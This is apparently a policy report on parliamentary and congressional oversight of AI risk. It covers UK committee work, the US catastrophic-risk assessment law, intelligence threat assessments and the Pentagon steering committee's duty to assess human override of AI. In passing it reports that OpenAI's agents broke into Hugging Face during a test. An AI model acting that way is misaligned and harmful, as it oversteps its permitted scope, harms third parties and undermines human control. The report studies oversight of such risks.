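On 30 November, Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: people must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

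Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed much of the committee's report, and the two do overlap on incident reporting, independent checks and human control. But Burnham attributed his announcement to the institute's letter, conversations with AI companies and discussions with other leaders. A rise in attacks had also increased concern. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI. The timing makes it plausible that the committee had some influence, but does not show that it changed the prime minister's mind.

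The inquiry's clearer achievement was to get positions on the record. Officials had to admit that the government was undecided, and four competing companies had to answer the same questions in public. The committee also gave other legislators a specific list against which to judge ministers. Judged against that list, the government's offer remained mostly voluntary. The Prime Minister's Office described an approach in which the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. These measures do not give the institute a right to see a model or give ministers the power to stop one.

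Burnham's announcement was not a formal reply to the report. Governments are expected to answer a committee's recommendations within two months, so this reply is due by 18 January 2027. The government does not appear to have published it by early December. Its reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. The deadline is not strict in practice, and the Joint Committee waited about three months for a response on the security strategy.

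The committee has kept its inquiry open to follow up its recommendations. On 27 November it asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment, including the confidential material the company had removed. Anthropic refused on 4 December, arguing that this material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic had a commercial reason not to publish the material, but not that this justified withholding it from a committee. His letter was a request, not a formal order. If Anthropic agrees, eleven members of Parliament will be able to judge how strong the evidence is, but they may not be free to explain their judgement to anyone else.

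## The US catastrophic risk assessment ordered by Congress

In December 2022 Congress ordered the US government to assess dangers that could cripple or end human civilisation, a category broad enough to include an AI accident. But the law requires a new report only every ten years. The intelligence agencies report on threats every year, and in March 2026 they described AI mainly as a contest with China and included a few lines on keeping machines under human control.

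### What the 2022 act requires

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), introduced in June, was a bill "to establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk". Congress included a version of it in that year's National Defense Authorization Act, which became law on 23 December. The final text assigns the work to the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) instead of a new committee.

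The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and existential risk as the possibility of human extinction. Under the U.S. Code section *Report required*, the secretary must give Congress expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and the next is due ten years later.

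Thirty years is much longer than the two or five years in the British register, so rare events look less remote. A danger with a 0.5 per cent chance every five years has about a 3 per cent chance over 30 years, because 1 − 0.995^6 is roughly 0.03. However, a legislator cannot tell from a 30-year figure whether the danger is greater next year or in 2050.

The secretary must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and sudden changes in the climate. The list in the U.S. Code ends with "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That phrase fits AI well, though Congress did not name AI there. It covers both accidents and attacks during development or use, so it would include a failure during a company's own tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

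The secretary must also work with officials from across the government. The U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* lists them in sixteen groups, including the defence secretary, the attorney general and the commerce official responsible for technical standards, whose agency houses CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. The director of national intelligence is not on the list, although the secretary can add others. The list still includes the head of the US Agency for International Development, which the government has since dismantled.

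Planning is supposed to follow the assessment. The government's Federal Interagency Operational Plans describe how agencies work together in an emergency. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2023) requires the secretary to add an annex to each plan with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophic incident. The strategy must provide for basic needs, including food, water, shelter, communications, health services and public safety.

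The U.S. Code defines a catastrophic incident by its effects, as any natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. American planners can therefore plan for the harm an AI agent might do without first deciding whether it can act maliciously, a decision British officials would have to make when scoring the risk.

Within a year of adding the annex, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy as part of the national exercise programme. A late annex therefore delays the exercise too. The act also calls for recommendations and a further report.

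### RAND's assessment of 2024

The homeland security department asked RAND, a research organisation that runs a study centre for it, to carry out the assessment. RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) at the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the first report to Congress. The report covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics (natural or engineered), sudden and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

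AI therefore got the same standing as nuclear war and pandemics, but the researchers also treated it as a hazard that could make the others worse. They warned that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and leave people disempowered, meaning no longer in charge of their own future. That last concern covers misuse as well as gradual loss of control, which is hard to fit into the British register.

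The evidence was much stronger for some of the six hazards than for others. Scientists can estimate how often large impacts and eruptions occur from the physical traces of past ones, and earlier outbreaks give some guide to natural pandemics. AI has no comparable record. Although Congress had asked for likelihoods, RAND did not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so Congress had no figure to compare with those for asteroids. RAND did conclude that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

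Two of RAND's recommendations are hard to reconcile for AI. One was to develop plans once an assessment has adequate evidence behind it, and the other was to use planning methods that accept that some uncertainty will never go away. A department that did not want to plan for AI could cite the first recommendation for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues against such delay because AI is changing quickly and waiting for definitive evidence carries its own risks.

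RAND's assessment is now best read as a record of what researchers knew in 2024. At the five-month doubling rate Narayan reported to the British Parliament, the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete would have grown 32-fold by December 2026. The assessment also predates the agent break-ins of summer 2026.

No second assessment appears to have followed, and the law does not require one until December 2033. It is unclear whether the department has added the annexes or FEMA has held the exercise. Members of the committees that receive the report could send a letter asking about both, and about whether any of the planning covers a disaster caused by AI.

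### The intelligence agencies' annual assessment

An intelligence law for the 2021 fiscal year requires the Annual Threat Assessment. The March 2026 edition focuses on the most direct and serious threats to the country, mainly over the following year (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March.

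The agencies gave AI its own section, about a page long, and called it a defining technology of the century. They noted that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and that it could help with weapons design and cyber operations. They named China as the most capable competitor and said it aims to overtake the United States by 2030. Much of the rest of the section is about the advanced chips that the largest models depend on.

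Two sentences in that section are about control. The agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and advised that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Gabbard (2026) went a little further in her statement to the committee, referring to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Her wording could apply to a machine with no foreign enemy behind it, so it is the closest the agencies came to describing loss of control.

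However, they gave no likelihood, scenario or warning sign for an AI system that acts against its operators. By contrast, they estimated elsewhere that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and that al-Qaeda probably had between 15,000 and 28,000 members. Advice that people should stay in control does not help legislators judge how likely a loss of control is.

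The same assessment covers some dangers that nobody intends, such as the accidental release of pathogens that advances in biotechnology could cause. The agencies could treat an AI accident in the same way. One defence of the agencies is that their job is to watch foreign adversaries, while American companies build the most capable models. But even within that job, they would be the obvious people to warn Congress if a Chinese developer were losing control of a model.

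Their account of misuse also has gaps, as the sections on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI. At the hearing, Gabbard linked AI to cyber attacks herself, citing an AI tool that attackers used in August 2025 to extort money from governments, health services and emergency services. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes that operation as run from China, but Gabbard named no country in her prepared statement.

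Defense One found that AI was far more prominent in the 2026 assessment than in the previous two, but that its use in election interference and disinformation had almost disappeared as a subject. Intelligence officials told senators about this threat at length in 2024, but neither the report nor the hearing meaningfully addressed it in 2026. The Trump administration had meanwhile closed or cut back government work against misinformation. A yearly report lets legislators notice such an omission and ask about it, but only if they compare editions.

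### A cleared committee's own review

The intelligence agencies offer policymakers further detail in classified briefings, which a cleared committee can use to check the public version. One such committee, the House Intelligence Committee, published a *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* dated 31 August 2026. In it, members of both parties looked back at the advice that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and considered whether the agencies are ready for newer threats.

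In this review, members mostly describe AI as something that helps America's enemies. They wrote that it speeds up cyber operations, produces propaganda and fake videos at little cost, and, combined with advances in biology, could help hostile groups develop biological agents. One of their 20 recommendations is to address the "Black Swan" risks of AI, meaning rare and extreme events that few people foresee. The risk they describe is that a frontier model could help terrorists build a weapon of mass destruction. This danger is serious but hardly unforeseen, since governments and AI companies have discussed it for years.

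The term would suit loss of control better, but the committee's passages on AI do not discuss systems that cause harm without a hostile user. They also do not mention the attack by OpenAI's agents, which happened only the month before.

Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, testified to the committee that the 9/11 Commission had found a failure of imagination in government. He said that AI presented a similar challenge, and that "the most important data points come from outside government, in private companies". The committee quoted this testimony to support its conclusions that the agencies must keep up with threats that use AI and must adopt AI faster themselves. It recommended that the agencies exchange more information with companies, but it did not propose requiring companies to disclose what they know.

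Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report...* said about a tenth of the review was devoted to AI and complained that it offered no specific measures against an AI disaster. The complaint is fair, since the committee asked the agencies and "policymakers more broadly" to consider carefully how to prevent the misuse of AI. It was much more precise on other subjects. It wanted the director of national intelligence to create a budget line in each agency for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public and commercial information), and the government's personnel office to create a career path in counterintelligence.

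The review also contains little sign of the committee's access to secrets. The AI passages rely largely on testimony and public reporting.

### Four tests of adequacy

Legislators can judge an assessment like this by what it covers, how often it is done, whether someone is named as responsible for it, and whether anyone has a duty to act on it. None of the three American documents does well on all four.

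| Test | 2022 act and RAND assessment | Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | House Intelligence Committee review, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of AI | Attacks and accidents, with no probability | Mainly rivalry with China and military use, with brief lines on control | Misuse by terrorists and hostile states |
| Frequency | Every ten years | Every year | One-off |
| Named owner | Homeland security secretary and FEMA, for the assessment and plans | Intelligence agencies, for the assessment only | Nobody for AI misuse |
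| Duty to act | Annexes, an exercise and recommendations | None beyond reporting | None |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, splits risk into threat (who might cause harm, and their intentions and abilities), vulnerability (where systems are open to failure or misuse), and consequence (the resulting harm). The longer report from the same think tank multiplies the three together, so an assessment that covers only one can miss much of the risk. If AI increased each part by half, the risk would grow to about 3.4 times its original level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), but an analyst who assessed only threat would see an increase of half.

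The formula works poorly when nobody intends harm. If only hostile people count as a threat, the threat is zero and so is the calculated risk, however weak the safeguards are. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that threat and vulnerability can overlap here, because poor oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that can turn the system itself into a threat. An assessor then cannot estimate the two separately and multiply them.

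Their booklet suggests that legislators could instead ask whether the relevant actor is a person, a person working with an AI system, or the AI system itself. The intelligence agencies and the House committee nearly always had people in mind. The 2022 act allows for all three kinds of actor and, at least as written, has the best coverage of the three documents.

A ten-year interval between assessments is far too long for AI, though it may be good enough for supervolcanoes. The yearly threat assessment is frequent enough, although it happened to come out four months before the attack on Hugging Face. It also focuses on the following year, so a danger that might arrive in five years falls outside its main period. A single 30-year estimate under the 2022 act would not identify that danger separately either.

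Congress could fix this without ordering a full assessment every year. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the government track a few early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own and how much AI research they carry out, and tie each one to a decision. For instance, Congress could require an update to the AI part of the assessment whenever an indicator passed a set level. British officials can already revise a scored risk when the evidence changes, but no such trigger obliges them to.

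The booklet also lists questions for legislators to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change that person's mind and whether it will arrive in time to act. The second question raises a problem for RAND's advice to plan once the evidence is adequate, because there might be no adequate evidence of a sudden loss of control until it happens.

The homeland security secretary is responsible for assessing catastrophic risk and for the plans that follow, with help from FEMA. The British government has not given any official comparable responsibility for AI as a chronic risk. But neither the secretary nor the head of FEMA is responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe, and FEMA's expertise is in disaster relief. The sixteen groups of partners are required only to take part, so none of them is responsible for prevention either.

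The House committee's review describes a body that Congress made responsible for a different danger, terrorism. Congress set up the National Counterterrorism Center after the 2001 attacks to bring together intelligence on terrorism and assign roles to other agencies, though the centre may not direct their operations. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit, after staff at the centre and the CIA had failed to connect the information they already held about him. Congress still knew which bodies to question about the failure. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists would give CAISI the lead on many of the measures for the most capable models, such as incident reporting and controls on access.

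The 2022 act creates the strongest duty to act of the three, because only it requires anyone to do more than write a report. Its duties mostly concern what happens after a disaster, though. The annexes and the exercise could reduce the consequences of an AI failure by getting food, water and medical care to people when ordinary services stop. They would do little about the vulnerabilities that allowed the failure, and they do not cover how to contain the system that caused it. The annexes are due whatever the assessment finds, so an alarming result on AI would not by itself require anything more.

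The intelligence agencies have no duty to reduce the threats they describe, and the House Intelligence Committee can only make recommendations. It can write them into the yearly intelligence authorisation bill, but other committees decide how much money the agencies get. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended either a single joint intelligence committee or committees with power over both authorisation and funding. Congress has done neither, and the House Intelligence Committee reports that the amounts authorised and provided still often differ. A cleared committee could therefore be convinced that an AI danger was real and still fail to get money for a response.

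The reports also go to different people. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the catastrophic risk report goes to the Senate's homeland security committee, the House's transportation committee and the armed services committees of both chambers. The intelligence committees, whose members are best placed to test the government's secret evidence on AI, do not receive this report, which has the widest coverage. The armed services committees are better placed than most to follow it up because they also write the yearly defence policy law, in which Congress has since given the Pentagon a separate duty to report on advanced AI.

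## The Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI

In December 2025 Congress ordered senior Pentagon officials to form a committee on AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, and to report their findings by 31 January 2027. Their tasks include assessing whether people could override such systems. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public sign that the committee had met.

The order is Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee counts the 2027 version of this yearly bill as the 66th. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress has to pass. A measure that might never get its own vote can therefore become law as one of the bill's hundreds of sections, as the catastrophic risk act did in 2022. The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI,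 many of them meant to speed up its use.

### What Section 1535 requires

The act gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, co-chair the committee. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, the department's chief AI officer, and the four under secretaries responsible for research, intelligence, finances and weapons purchases.

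The list does not include the under secretary for policy, who normally has to approve new autonomous weapons, or the director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees weapons testing. The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from "innovation centers" in a network that the act defines as including companies and universities. The secretary does not have to invite any outsiders.

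*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) gives the committee's members six duties. They must forecast how current technology could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They must also write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's and for reducing their risks, and analyse how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect commanders. Finally, they must examine how adversaries might develop AI and how the United States could defend itself against it.

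The committee's remaining duty, and the one most relevant to loss of control, is to produce a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI. The strategy must cover whether commanders could keep oversight of their missions and whether people could override an AI system by "technical, policy, or other operational controls". A thorough answer would explain who can switch off a system during an operation, how long that would take, and whether the unit could carry on without it. However, the strategy's guardrails must preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical", and the department decides what is practical.

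The committee must meet at least once every three months. If it had started on time, it would have had to meet at least three times before the report is due and at least seven times before it closes on 31 December 2027. The deputy secretary must send the report to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The required recipients therefore include the legislators who control the department's money, but not the intelligence committees. The main report must be unclassified and public, though officials can put classified material in an annex.

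### What changed from the Senate bill

The section closely follows *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate on 31 July 2025. House and Senate negotiators included a revised version in the compromise defence bill that December, as reported in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

| Feature | Senate bill, July 2025 | Act, December 2025 | Effect on Congress's view |
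|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee | A wider subject, with less pressure to deal with AGI directly |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None | No agreed test of whether the report covers the right systems |
| Members | Senior department officials, plus others the secretary chooses | The same | No guaranteed outside view |
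| Duties | Five, with more on how to pay for AI | Six, with more on risk and human control | More safety findings to check |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months | A simple fact that members can ask about |
| Public release | The unclassified part of the report | The same | The public and other committees can read it |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | The same | Eleven months after the report deadline with nothing further due |

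Rounds's definition would have given Congress a standard to hold officials to, but officials could have delayed by arguing that no system would meet it for years. The act's wording, systems "more advanced than any existing", makes that argument harder because there is always a next model. But a model that doesn't exist when officials start writing the policy may be in use by the time they report. Read literally, the act would then no longer require a policy for that model. Its duties on military networks and oversight would still apply, because they cover any "advanced or general purpose" AI.

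The changes to the committee's duties are a clearer gain for safety. Rounds's bill called for ethical and policy guardrails but did not contain the word "risk". It also called for officials to consider purchase commitments, loans and partnerships with companies. The negotiators dropped those details and added risk reduction, technical guardrails and the assessment of human override.

### Section 1533 and the models already in use

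The steering committee looks ahead, while Section 1533 covers the AI models the department uses now or is considering buying. It requires a cross-department team under the chief AI officer to write a standard method for assessing them. In July 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a team under the same official, according to *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims some credit for keeping the section in the final bill.

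The two sections share a timetable that runs for five years.

| Deadline | What the department must do | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Form the steering committee | Nothing |
| 1 June 2026 | Form the model assessment team | A briefing within 30 days of completion |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose lead organisations for different uses of AI | A briefing within 30 days of completion |
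| 31 January 2027 | Finish the steering committee's report | The report |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method and rules for governing models | A briefing within 30 days of completion |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | A briefing within 30 days of completion |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and hand over its work | Yearly reports on its successor for three years |

If officials finish assessing the major systems on the last permitted day, Congress should have its briefing by 31 January 2028. But each briefing is due 30 days after the work is complete, so a department that misses a deadline also postpones the briefing at which it would have to explain why. Congress could prevent this by setting a calendar date for each briefing, whether or not the work is finished.

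The assessment method must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the department sets the standards itself, and nothing in the section stops it from using a system that performs poorly. Basumallik and colleagues see some merit in letting the department set the standards, because standards written into law can go out of date quickly, but they think Congress should have explained vague terms such as "governance structures".

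A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports the department's work, and it affects a computer system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. A very powerful model used only by a small group of planners or cyber operators could fall below the 500-user threshold. That threshold is otherwise low for a department with more than three million potential users, the figure Stanley (2026) gave a House subcommittee in May.

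The definition also excludes systems that the department uses only for research or testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a similar Pentagon system could fall outside the compulsory assessments. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exclusions may cover the most advanced and hardest-to-monitor systems.

### Whether the committee has met

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing that the department had formed the steering committee on time or held a first meeting. No confirmation appears to have followed by early December. Congress did not require the department to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it broke the law. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the members have spent most of a year on the subject or have not yet started.

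At least one senator, Jim Banks, asked for more information. On 3 March, he wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, requesting a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The department may have given the briefing in private, but it had no legal duty to do so.

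Banks also suggested six areas for the committee to study, all connected with China. He asked how well the United States could detect secret Chinese AI projects, and whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead. The second question now looks well chosen, because METR later found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. But Banks did not ask how the Pentagon would keep control of its own systems. If officials follow the letter, they will put most of their effort into the duties concerning adversaries and less into human override.

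Even if the committee is meeting, the senior officials may not be doing the work. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act gives it no staff or budget of its own, and that busy members may send subordinates who lack the authority to settle disagreements. Legislators could check this without seeing anything secret by asking when the committee met, who attended in person and who is drafting the report.

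### What the fiscal 2027 bill adds

The House passed its version of the next defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and the House published its own text the same day. Some differences between the chambers remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

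The versions that the armed services committees wrote earlier in the year had several new provisions on AI. Basumallik and colleagues list measures on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, using AI agents at large scale, and competition among suppliers, but mention no change to the steering committee. Incident reporting would be useful after the summer's break-ins, but requiring officers to report to their own department does not by itself inform Congress.

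Both committees also wanted new rules for autonomous weapons. The House version would have given the department a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version was more detailed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes it as emphasising human judgement and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

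The texts released in December may differ from these drafts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme on automated tools for protecting data in AI systems, a modest measure compared with the proposals on autonomous weapons.

In June, Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed a much more ambitious plan. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Its staff would run exercises on crises caused by advanced AI and plan responses, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. They would also look for gaps in the department's legal powers.

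Harrigan's amendment would inform Congress more regularly than Section 1535 does. It would require a first report within 180 days and further reports every year, and officials would have to set benchmarks and explain any they missed. The amendment also defines AGI and requires the department to describe different levels of it. The 8 December House text has no section with the amendment's title in the part of the bill where Harrigan wanted it, though negotiators could have moved some of its ideas elsewhere.

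The yearly cycle limits how soon Congress can use the steering committee's work. Legislators wrote the 2027 bill before the committee's report was due, so the report's findings can first influence the 2028 bill. If the armed services committees follow this year's calendar, they will draft that bill by June 2027. A report four or five months late could miss the 2028 bill. The steering committee will close at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

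### Making the department report

Section 1535 sets no automatic penalty for a late report, though members of Congress can complain, write letters or call the deputy secretary to a hearing.

Congress sometimes withholds funds until the department delivers a particular report. Several sections of the defence bill that the Senate committee approved in June, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), would do this. One would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress received a briefing on a laboratory project. Two others would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who sits on the steering committee. The sums are small compared with a defence budget of more than $1 trillion, but senior officials notice limits on their travel. Congress could attach a similar condition to the AI report.

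Congress can also require the department to report when specific events occur. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its rules on autonomous weapons, and to explain why in an unclassified letter. The 2024 act had already required a briefing within 30 days of any change to those rules, and the 2025 act added yearly reports on the weapons themselves through 2029. A similar duty for advanced AI might apply whenever an AI system ignored an order to stop. Congress would then learn of the problem within weeks instead of waiting for the next scheduled report.

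Reports also take up staff time, and old requirements accumulate. The Senate committee's bill would repeal some of them. Congress would probably learn more about AI from a few well-chosen reporting requirements with firm deadlines than from a long list that officials treat as paperwork.

### Officials judging their own department

The steering committee's members will report on a department they help to run, and some of them are responsible for spreading AI through it. In *Organization*, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) describes its job as "accelerating" the adoption of AI. Since 2025 that office has been part of the research and engineering organisation, whose head also sits on the committee. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the department renamed the AI office in November 2026 but left its mission unchanged.

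In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, described the military's adoption of AI as "a race". Secretary Hegseth wrote in it that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who concluded that a system was too hard to control would be contradicting the secretary, and the deputy secretary would have to approve that conclusion before it reached Congress. The act does not require the report to include dissenting views or anyone outside the department to review it.

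Some of the department's internal oversight is understaffed. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO, Congress's auditor, also found large cuts to the civilian staff who oversee weapons testing and warned that continued shortages would make effective oversight difficult.

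The case for relying on insiders is that they can see secret plans and change them. The comptroller can propose money for manual backups, the services' deputy chiefs can change how they train their forces, and the under secretary for intelligence can compare the forecasts with classified evidence about China. When RAND's researchers warned of an AI catastrophe in 2024, they had no authority to order anyone to prepare for one. An outside panel would have to persuade mostly the same people who sit on this committee. Basumallik and colleagues add that the department has used similar committees to spur work on software and autonomous systems.

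Senior officials' authority to change plans is a good reason to put them on the committee, but it does not show that Congress should rely on their report alone. They can also use that authority to leave unwelcome findings out of the report. Congress could keep the committee as it is and ask GAO to review the report and its secret annex. The auditors could start with the assessment of human override, checking whether commanders had practised switching off an AI system during an exercise and what happened when they tried.

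## Proposals for a US joint committee or commission on AI

No single committee of the US Congress is responsible for AI. In autumn 2026 several Democrats proposed one, either in the Senate alone or jointly with the House, and Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, called for a commission that would include outsiders. By early December Congress did not appear to have created any of these bodies. Their supporters had left many details open, often including whether a new committee could write law.

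### How Congress divides the work

Congress organises its committees mainly around departments and agencies, so many committees share the work on AI, which most agencies use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), as updated in May 2026, lists fifteen committees with a part in AI policy, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. It omits the two appropriations committees, which control funding. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least ten AI hearings held by eight committees or subcommittees in about four months.

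In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The incident could concern at least eleven committees. The table lists questions about it alongside the committees best placed to ask them.

| Question about the incident | Senate committee | House committee | Law they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did OpenAI test and contain its agents? | Commerce | Science; Energy and Commerce | Federal testing of AI models and rules for companies |
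| Could the government have helped the victim sooner? | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security | Powers of CISA, the civilian cyber security agency |
| Did anyone commit a crime? | Judiciary | Judiciary | Criminal law on hacking |
| Could a hostile state use similar agents? | Intelligence | Intelligence | Duties of the intelligence agencies |
| Does the Pentagon use the same models? | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defence policy |

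Any of these committees could invite OpenAI to testify, but some can compel testimony more easily than others. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can demand documents and witnesses without the other party's consent, and anyone who refuses risks being held in contempt. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was still seeking the same power in May. His committee oversees the agency that houses CAISI, so the senators who know most about federal testing of AI models did not have the easiest way to obtain a company's records.

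Changing the law is harder than calling witnesses because each committee has authority over only part of the subject. The House Science Committee has approved a bill on reporting AI incidents. The Senate's homeland security committee has approved one that would make developers guard against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and the Senate Judiciary Committee has worked on a plan to license advanced AI. A law combining these proposals would need support from several committees. The House speaker can send a bill to more than one committee, and each can delay or rewrite its part. The Senate usually sends a bill to one committee, whose members may know little about the rest of the subject.

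Congress also divides the information it receives among its committees. For example, a secret annex to the Pentagon steering committee's report would not automatically reach the committees that oversee civilian AI.

An advantage of this arrangement is that if one chair has no interest in an incident, or is too friendly with the company involved, another can investigate.

### Earlier attempts at coordination

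Senate leaders have already tried to coordinate the chamber's work on AI. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators began holding private forums with executives and researchers. Some senators were annoyed that they could not ask questions, and a source complained to Axios (2024) of "a little bit of bogarting of territory". The group published a list of priorities in 2024 but could not send bills to the full Senate. Schumer therefore urged the existing committee chairs to do so, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

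A bipartisan House task force published a 273-page report at the end of 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* objected that the word "catastrophic" appeared only once, in a footnote. Counting words is a crude test, but the task force, like Schumer's group, was limited because it relied on other committees to turn its advice into law.

### The Senate select committee

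Interest revived in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within a few years. Within days, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders to create a select committee that would begin work with the new Congress in January 2027. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, describes a committee with members and leaders from both parties. It would have subpoena power, hold hearings on national security, jobs, elections, infrastructure and other subjects, and then recommend legislation. Later that month, Senator Ben Ray Luján also called for a bipartisan select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

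On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats, asking them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). It would complement the existing committees. Hickenlooper did not specify its size, duration or staffing needs, or whether it could see classified information or write legislation.

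He was more specific about policy, calling for outside evaluation of AI systems and protection against cyber and biological risks. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI. He had compared the regulation frontier models need with the rules for nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*.

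Hickenlooper added that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. That argument might persuade Democratic leaders to create the committee, but it would give Republicans less reason to join.

### The joint committee

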